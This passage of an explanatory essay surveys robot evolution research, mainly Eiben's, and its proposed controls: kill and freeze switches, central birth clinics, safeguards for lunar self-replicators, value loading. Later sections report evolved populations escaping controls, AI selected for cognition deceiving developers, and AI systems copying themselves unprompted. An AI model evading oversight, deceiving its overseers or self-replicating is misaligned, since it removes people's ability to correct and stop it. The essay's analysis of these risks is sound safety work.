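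The team built five winning designs for four tasks. The best design for turning objects had two working fingers and a useless stump. The physical robot turned objects it had not been trained on at an average of 1.39 radians per second, almost twice the 0.74 reported for the best earlier design of this kind. Another robot picked up unfamiliar objects in eight out of ten attempts.

The reality gap remains. In simulation, the two-fingered robot had reached 3.66 radians per second, and the robot that picked things up had succeeded 99% of the time. The simulated and physical tests used different objects, so the gap does not explain all of the difference. Guo and colleagues list the lack of real-world feedback as a limitation, but they also write of the "necessity of simulation". They argue that without it, evolution is too expensive for all but the simplest robots, and cite Brodbeck's cubes as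 the example. RoboFab's output of ten robots a week supports their argument.

The same laboratory at Northwestern University, led by Sam Kriegman, made the robots that were in the news in September 2026. Parolari (2026), in *Una IA dejó que generaciones de robots compitieran dentro de una simulación*, wrote that an algorithm had mutated and crossed designs over successive generations. The study behind the story came out in *PNAS* in March. Its preprint, *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025), describes a different method, Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to estimate which untested designs are most promising. This method does not require a population of parents and offspring, so "evolution" describes it only loosely.

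Yu and colleagues built four robots from modules, each a jointed pair of rods with its own motor, battery and computer that can roll, turn and jump alone. Three of the designs, with three, four and five modules, came from the search, and the fourth was designed by hand. All four robots walked outdoors on surfaces such as grass, sand and mud without further training, although they had learned on a flat simulated floor. With a controller trained to handle damage, the hand-designed robot kept moving after losing modules.

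People bolt the modules together, and the robots cannot yet attach new modules or copy themselves. Yu and colleagues suggest that varied designs would allow further selection in the field. Reusable modules would also avoid the hours of printing that slowed RoboFab. Physical evolution may well begin with robots like these if it becomes practical.

### Robots that reproduce "within a decade"

In a 2021 paper on the ethics of robot evolution, Eiben and colleagues wrote that the first robots to reproduce and evolve "(semi-)autonomously" were likely to arrive within a decade, by late 2031. In his feasibility paper of the same year, Eiben expected a working factory, a training facility and a test ground to be running together within five to ten years. Nitschke and Eiben wrote in *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution* that automated printing of motors, processors and sensors might become possible in the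 coming decade. They acknowledged that, as of 2022, real robots did not seem able to reproduce and evolve.

Half of the decade has passed, and the word "semi" makes the forecast hard to judge. On a generous reading, Brodbeck's mother robot had met the forecast six years before Eiben and colleagues made it, because an arm built the offspring and a program selected the parents. On a stricter reading, a population of robots would have to choose mates, have their offspring built automatically and adapt over many generations with little human help, which no project described here has achieved. Buchanan and colleagues, Eiben among them, concluded in 2024 that near-complete autonomy was "not yet feasible" because of faults in fabrication.

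A laboratory could plausibly meet the stricter standard by 2031 with a few dozen modular robots and a simple task. The parts exist separately, and the assembly faults are ordinary engineering problems. A population that evolves useful, custom-built bodies in hardware is much less likely by then. It would need far faster fabrication and have to compete with simulators that already test thousands of robots in the time it takes to print one.

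## Risk and control in Eiben's work before and after the Review

Four years before the Review, Eiben raised the need for a way to stop robots that reproduce. In the 2011 paper that introduced the evolution of things, he and his colleagues listed five "grand challenges" for the field, including preventing "runaway evolution". By this they meant uncontrolled growth of an evolving population, possibly with new and unwanted features. Biologists use "runaway" differently, for sexual selection that exaggerates a useless trait.

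One precaution is to experiment only in sealed facilities, as microbiologists do with dangerous germs. Eiben and colleagues pointed out that this would rule out many of their intended uses, such as robot companions, waste-eating organisms and medical robots inside the body. Populations that live among people would need a "kill switch" so that human supervisors could shut the system down. Eiben and colleagues also wanted a "freeze switch" that would detect when the evolving objects had the required properties and then stop further evolution without killing the system. They did not explain how to build either switch. This is a serious gap for bacteria or tiny robots that reproduce wherever they are, because a switch would have to reach all of them.

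By 2014, Eiben had proposed controlling larger robots through a Birth Clinic. He calls it a kill switch, but closing it would only prevent new births, so it is closer to the freeze switch of 2011. Robots that had already left the clinic would keep operating, and people would need another way to deal with any that were dangerous.

The Review's long-term forecast includes robots that reproduce without human-operated factories. Eiben and colleagues had worried about this kind of system in 2011, but the Review does not discuss risk.

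Fumiya Iida, whose Cambridge laboratory built the "mother robot", wrote in *How we built a robot that can evolve* (2015) that evolving robots need careful monitoring but are not dangerous, because engineers build technology piece by piece and understand how it works. He concluded that his robots "will always be, within our expected boundaries and control".

Iida was right about the robots he had, which could not build anything, but his argument does not support "always". In the same article, he said the robots' designs and movements had surprised his team, and he saw no reason why later robots could not become mother robots. Engineers can understand every part of a robot and every rule of an evolutionary algorithm without knowing what the algorithm will produce.

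### Self-replicating machines on the Moon

In 2019 Eiben considered a case in which nobody would be nearby to close a clinic. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, was developing a machine that would copy itself from lunar materials and build infrastructure on the Moon. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, calculated that if every machine made two copies, there would be about two million machines after 13 generations. This growth is the main attraction of self-replication and also its main danger. They considered six safeguards, which they compared to the layers of a navy's air defences:

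| Safeguard | What it prevents | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A central factory builds every machine | Exponential growth | Removes much of the benefit of self-replication |
| Sodium and chlorine come only from Earth | Making magnets, glass and silicones | Would not work on Mars |
| Tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium come from a central lunar supply | Making motors and tool steel | Supply hubs become bottlenecks as the population grows |
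| Neural networks have fixed settings | Learning | Circuits vary slightly and may need adjusting |
| Machines cannot transmit to one another | Pooling computing power | Ellery and Eiben did not work out the details |
| Error-correcting codes protect the genotype | Mutation, and so evolution | Needs extra memory, and rare errors may still get through |

Error correction works by storing redundant information. In the simplest version, a machine keeps three copies of each instruction, and if one copy changes, the machine follows the other two. This suits engineers who want machines that multiply without evolving, but it is no use for the evolution of things, which depends on copying with changes.

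Ellery and Eiben rejected the central factory as impractical and relied mainly on error correction and control of the two supplies. They doubted that engineers could allow some learning and evolution while steering both, and warned that partial control is worse than none because people would wrongly believe they were in charge. Ellery returned to the safeguards in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* and judged that only error correction, not control of supplies, would suit the machines discussed there. Withholding a material works only if the machines cannot get it elsewhere.

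### Second-order engineering

Risk became the main subject in *Robot Evolution: Ethical Concerns* (2021), which Eiben wrote with the ecologist Jacintha Ellers and the philosophers Gerben Meynen and Sven Nyholm. They cite the Review for their premise that evolution is about to move from software into hardware. They argue that this move would change the role of engineers from designing robots (ordinary, first-order engineering) to designing an evolutionary system that designs robots (second-order engineering).

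In an interview with Emil Rijcken, Eiben said that people still specify the genetic code, the mutation and recombination operators, the fitness function, the conditions for reproduction and any learning methods. But they do not choose the robots that result. Evolution produces many failures before it succeeds, and each new form might behave harmfully. Evolution also puts existing features to new uses, which makes large changes especially hard to predict.

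The NASA engineers who evolved an antenna were also doing second-order engineering, but nobody had reason to fear the result. The engineers could discard thousands of bad designs in simulation and test the winner before launch. Physical evolution is riskier because it has to build and run the bad designs too.

Eiben and colleagues contrast their concern with warnings about superintelligence, which many people dismiss because they doubt it will arrive soon. Evolving robots might need only animal-level intelligence to do serious harm, because they have bodies and large numbers of simple individuals can cooperate, as ants and wasps do. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on there being large numbers of robots.

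### Multiplication, maladaptation and domination

The 2021 paper describes three risks. One is multiplication risk, the danger that robots reproduce so fast that they use up space, energy or raw materials. Eiben and colleagues compare this to a plague of locusts, in which no single insect matters but the swarm can strip crops from a vast area.

*How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) had independently reached a similar conclusion. It argued that artificial agents that reproduced autonomously would occasionally multiply into "a plague", and that their overall goal of fast reproduction would probably conflict with human goals. That argument assumes that the agents gather their own materials and energy, as locusts do. Robots that depend on a store of manufactured motors and processors do not, so multiplication is a risk of a technology that nobody has yet built.

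Maladaptation risk is the danger that robots evolve features that help them with their task but harm people. For example, robots might dismantle houses for the stones, cut up car tyres for the rubber or, in the most extreme case, hurt people who got in their way. The name is slightly misleading, since these robots would be very well adapted to their task. The fault would lie in the fitness function, which rewards success at the task without accounting for the damage.

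This is the most immediate of the three risks, because even a single evolved robot that cannot reproduce by itself could injure someone in a laboratory. *A good body is all you need* (2021), a study of simulated robot design, notes that robots with arbitrary bodies have more ways to move and so more ways to surprise their designers. If such robots worked close to people, their unexpected behavior could injure or kill someone.

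Penalising damage in the fitness function only partly solves the problem. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) gives the example of a cleaning robot that loses fitness when it breaks a vase. It still has to break one during training before the penalty can have any effect. This is harmless in simulation, but physical evolution would involve breaking a real vase. The paper suggests practising on simulated versions of the problem, such as mazes with deep holes or fragile objects, and training models to block unsafe actions.

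Domination risk is the danger that robots become superior to people intellectually, physically or "emotionally", meaning more stable and consistent. They might then arrange people's lives, however kindly, as a parent limits where a child may go. People would lose some autonomy even if nobody was physically harmed. Eiben and colleagues say that this would emerge from the robots' capabilities rather than directly from selection. But they do not explain why evolved robots would be more likely to dominate people than equally capable robots designed by engineers, so this is the weakest of the three as an argument about evolution.

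### Controlling an evolving population

Eiben and colleagues propose three controls, of which central reproduction is the most concrete. If robots can be born only in one or a few centres, people can count them, limit how many are born each day, test each newborn before release and stop all births in an emergency.

Ellery and Eiben had called this measure impractical two years earlier. The assessments differ partly because the robots have different purposes. A lunar replicator is valuable because it multiplies without a central factory, whereas researchers in a laboratory on Earth want a good robot and don't need exponential growth. But Eiben also wants evolving robots for distant planets, where the case for independence from people is strongest and a central switch is hardest to supervise.

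Prediction is the second control. Simulations would show where evolution was heading, so that people could intervene in time. Robots can log their actions, sensor readings and internal processes in far more detail than researchers can get from animals. Eiben and colleagues admit that predicting the evolution of real robots is not currently possible, but point out that weather and epidemic models are useful without being exact.

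They take the third control, value loading, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Designers would give robots goals that are safe for people, such as having no wish to reproduce outside the centre. But in an evolving population, mutation and recombination can alter an inherited goal as easily as the shape of a leg, so someone would have to check that each newborn robot still had the safe goals.

The same difficulty affects all three controls. If a control happens to constrain some robots less, and they leave more offspring as a result, later generations will contain more robots like them. Eiben and colleagues therefore expect a kind of arms race, in which people must keep updating their controls. They also note that people grow fond of robots. Lovable features could spread because they make a supervisor more generous with energy or more reluctant to use the switch.

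How fast this would happen depends on how reproduction works. The ability to avoid a control spreads only if it leads to more offspring. When people choose the parents and a factory builds every robot, most ways of avoiding control do not lead to more offspring, although influencing the people who choose still could. Central reproduction therefore removes much of the selection pressure against the other two controls. Small populations also slow the process, because a few dozen robots contain far less variation than the billions of bacteria in which drug resistance evolves.

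Emma Hart of Edinburgh Napier University, who worked with Eiben on the Autonomous Robot Evolution project, reached the same conclusion. In remarks that ZME Science quoted in 2022, she warned that evolution might create robots "with unintended behaviors that could cause damage or even harm humans". She suggested limiting the supply of materials and monitoring the robots to predict problems. But she thought "the most obvious and effective solution" was central reproduction with a human overseer who has a kill switch. The overseer is an important addition because a kill switch is useful only if someone is watching and willing to use it.

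Nitschke and Eiben turned the idea into a rule that nobody should set up a physically evolving robot system without a fail-safe way to stop it. They rejected robotic equivalents of pregnancy, egg-laying and cell division because these would let robots reproduce anywhere. Yet in the same chapter they propose dropping mobile robot factories into remote and hostile places, where the factories could run for as long as their power lasts. Reproduction would still be centralized in such a factory, but they do not say who would supervise it or how that person would reach the off switch.

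### Who is responsible

If an evolved robot injures someone, its makers can truthfully say that they neither designed nor foresaw what it did. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a situation in which someone ought to answer for a serious risk but it isn't obvious who. Eiben and colleagues want to close this gap through meaningful human control, which may be indirect but must leave people responsible for the outcome.

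Eiben and colleagues use a theory by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven that sets two conditions. "Tracking" requires a system to behave in line with human interests and values. "Tracing" requires that at least one person connected with its behaviour understands how the process works and why it matters morally and socially. They add that people should be able to monitor the process as they can follow a parcel.

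Eiben and colleagues think their controls meet much of the tracking condition, because a reproduction centre and good predictions would show people whether the robots were serving human interests. But detecting harmful robots would not stop the harm, and the kill switch only prevents more robots from being produced. The controls therefore provide monitoring more than tracking. As for tracing, they concede that nobody yet understands well enough how robot evolution unfolds.

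They hope that good records will help. A laboratory can log the family tree of every robot, and it can test each new genotype for safety and destroy any that fail before building the robot. The records would help investigators after an accident. The safety test is harder, because it has to predict behaviour from a genotype. The Autonomous Robot Evolution project's simulations had not shown that small ridges between floor tiles would trap wheeled robots, and it is much harder to foresee how robots might cause harm among people.

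Maternowska (2023), in *Dylematy etyczne związane z ewolucją robotów*, adopted the paper's risks and controls and added four responsibility gaps that Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci had distinguished for AI in general. There may be nobody to blame for an accident, nobody who can explain a decision to the person it affects, nobody who answers to the public, or nobody who accepts a duty to prevent harm.

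This last gap is the easiest to close for evolving robots, because a laboratory or regulator can decide before the first robot is born who tests newborns and who controls the switch. Blame is harder to assign after many generations, but Maternowska notes that bureaucracies and corporations also cause harm for which no single person is clearly at fault.

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of humanoid robots that keep changing their own behaviour after deployment, finds that safety standards are written for machines whose behaviour is fixed before certification. There is no clear procedure for recertifying a robot that changes and no agreed way to audit the change, and the law has not settled whether the manufacturer or the operator is responsible. These robots change only their software. A robot population whose bodies also changed would fit the standards even less well.

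### Protecting the robots

Eiben and colleagues also ask whether people might owe something to evolving robots. They suggest that people might come to see the robots as a form of life, because they would reproduce, move and consume energy, and because they would be products of evolution as well as of human design. People might then feel obligations towards the robots, as many do towards whales and dogs, and might regard using the kill switch as killing.

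These reasons may well predict how people will feel, but they do not show that robots deserve protection. Bacteria reproduce and have evolved, yet hardly anyone objects to killing them with disinfectant. People usually protect whales and dogs because these animals can suffer, and neither reproduction nor an evolutionary history shows that a robot can. The kill switch is also a poor example, since closing a reproduction centre leaves every existing robot running. Destroying robots that fail a newborn test would be a better one. Still, if enough people felt protective of robots, supervisors might hesitate to use their controls, whether or not the feeling was justified.

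### Whether the warning is premature

Runaway evolution looks unlikely with the hardware built so far. A population built in a factory like RoboFab stops growing as soon as people stop supplying components.

Eiben and colleagues anticipate the objection that their concerns are far-fetched, and reply that it will probably be too late if people start to think about these problems only when they arise. This is a good argument for central reproduction, which is a basic choice about how a system works and would be hard to impose on robots that already reproduced by themselves. Requiring it would also restrict almost nothing now, because a factory is the only way to make such robots. The argument is weaker for detailed rules on prediction or value loading, since nobody knows what the robots will be like.

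Eiben has kept to this position. In VU Amsterdam's *Are the robots taking over?*, he says that intelligent robots do not threaten humanity, because they lack self-awareness and do not act to preserve themselves. But he calls the risk from uncontrolled reproduction "real" and gives the birth clinic as his solution. His reassurance applies better to present robots than to those he hopes to evolve. If the environment determines which robots survive, as he proposed in 2014, selection will favour robots that behave as if they wanted to preserve themselves. He also told Rijcken that he did not know how to limit evolution without disabling it.

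The 2021 paper describes robots that evolve in simulation as "safely limited to virtual worlds". By 2026 some biologists were more worried about software. In *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* that April, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (the biologist who wrote about major transitions with Maynard Smith) argued that AI systems might soon undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control.

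Much of Müller and colleagues' reasoning matches Eiben's. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, illustrates it with the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. Unless control of reproduction is perfect, selection will favour whatever escapes it, so Müller and colleagues want control to be central and complete. They add that farmers have bred animals to be easier to control over thousands of years, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may make it better at deceiving them. This argument applies less to robots that people breed for walking or exploring.

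In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that the danger is further away. He compares current AI development to domestication, because people set the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. The same is true of the physical robot experiments so far. Boudry and his critics agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but disagree about how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and argue that people should act before the danger is obvious because the stakes are so high. Copying a program is far quicker than printing and assembling a robot, so multiplication is a more urgent risk for software than for the machines Eiben had in mind.

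Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest a way to make such warnings testable. They propose assessing whether a system can replicate autonomously, pass on changes, generate variation, undergo selection and act on its environment, and tightening controls as it crosses set thresholds. By these criteria, the Autonomous Robot Evolution project already had heredity, variation and selection, but not autonomous replication. A regulator could therefore monitor how much human work each robot birth still requires and who controls the supply of motors and processors.
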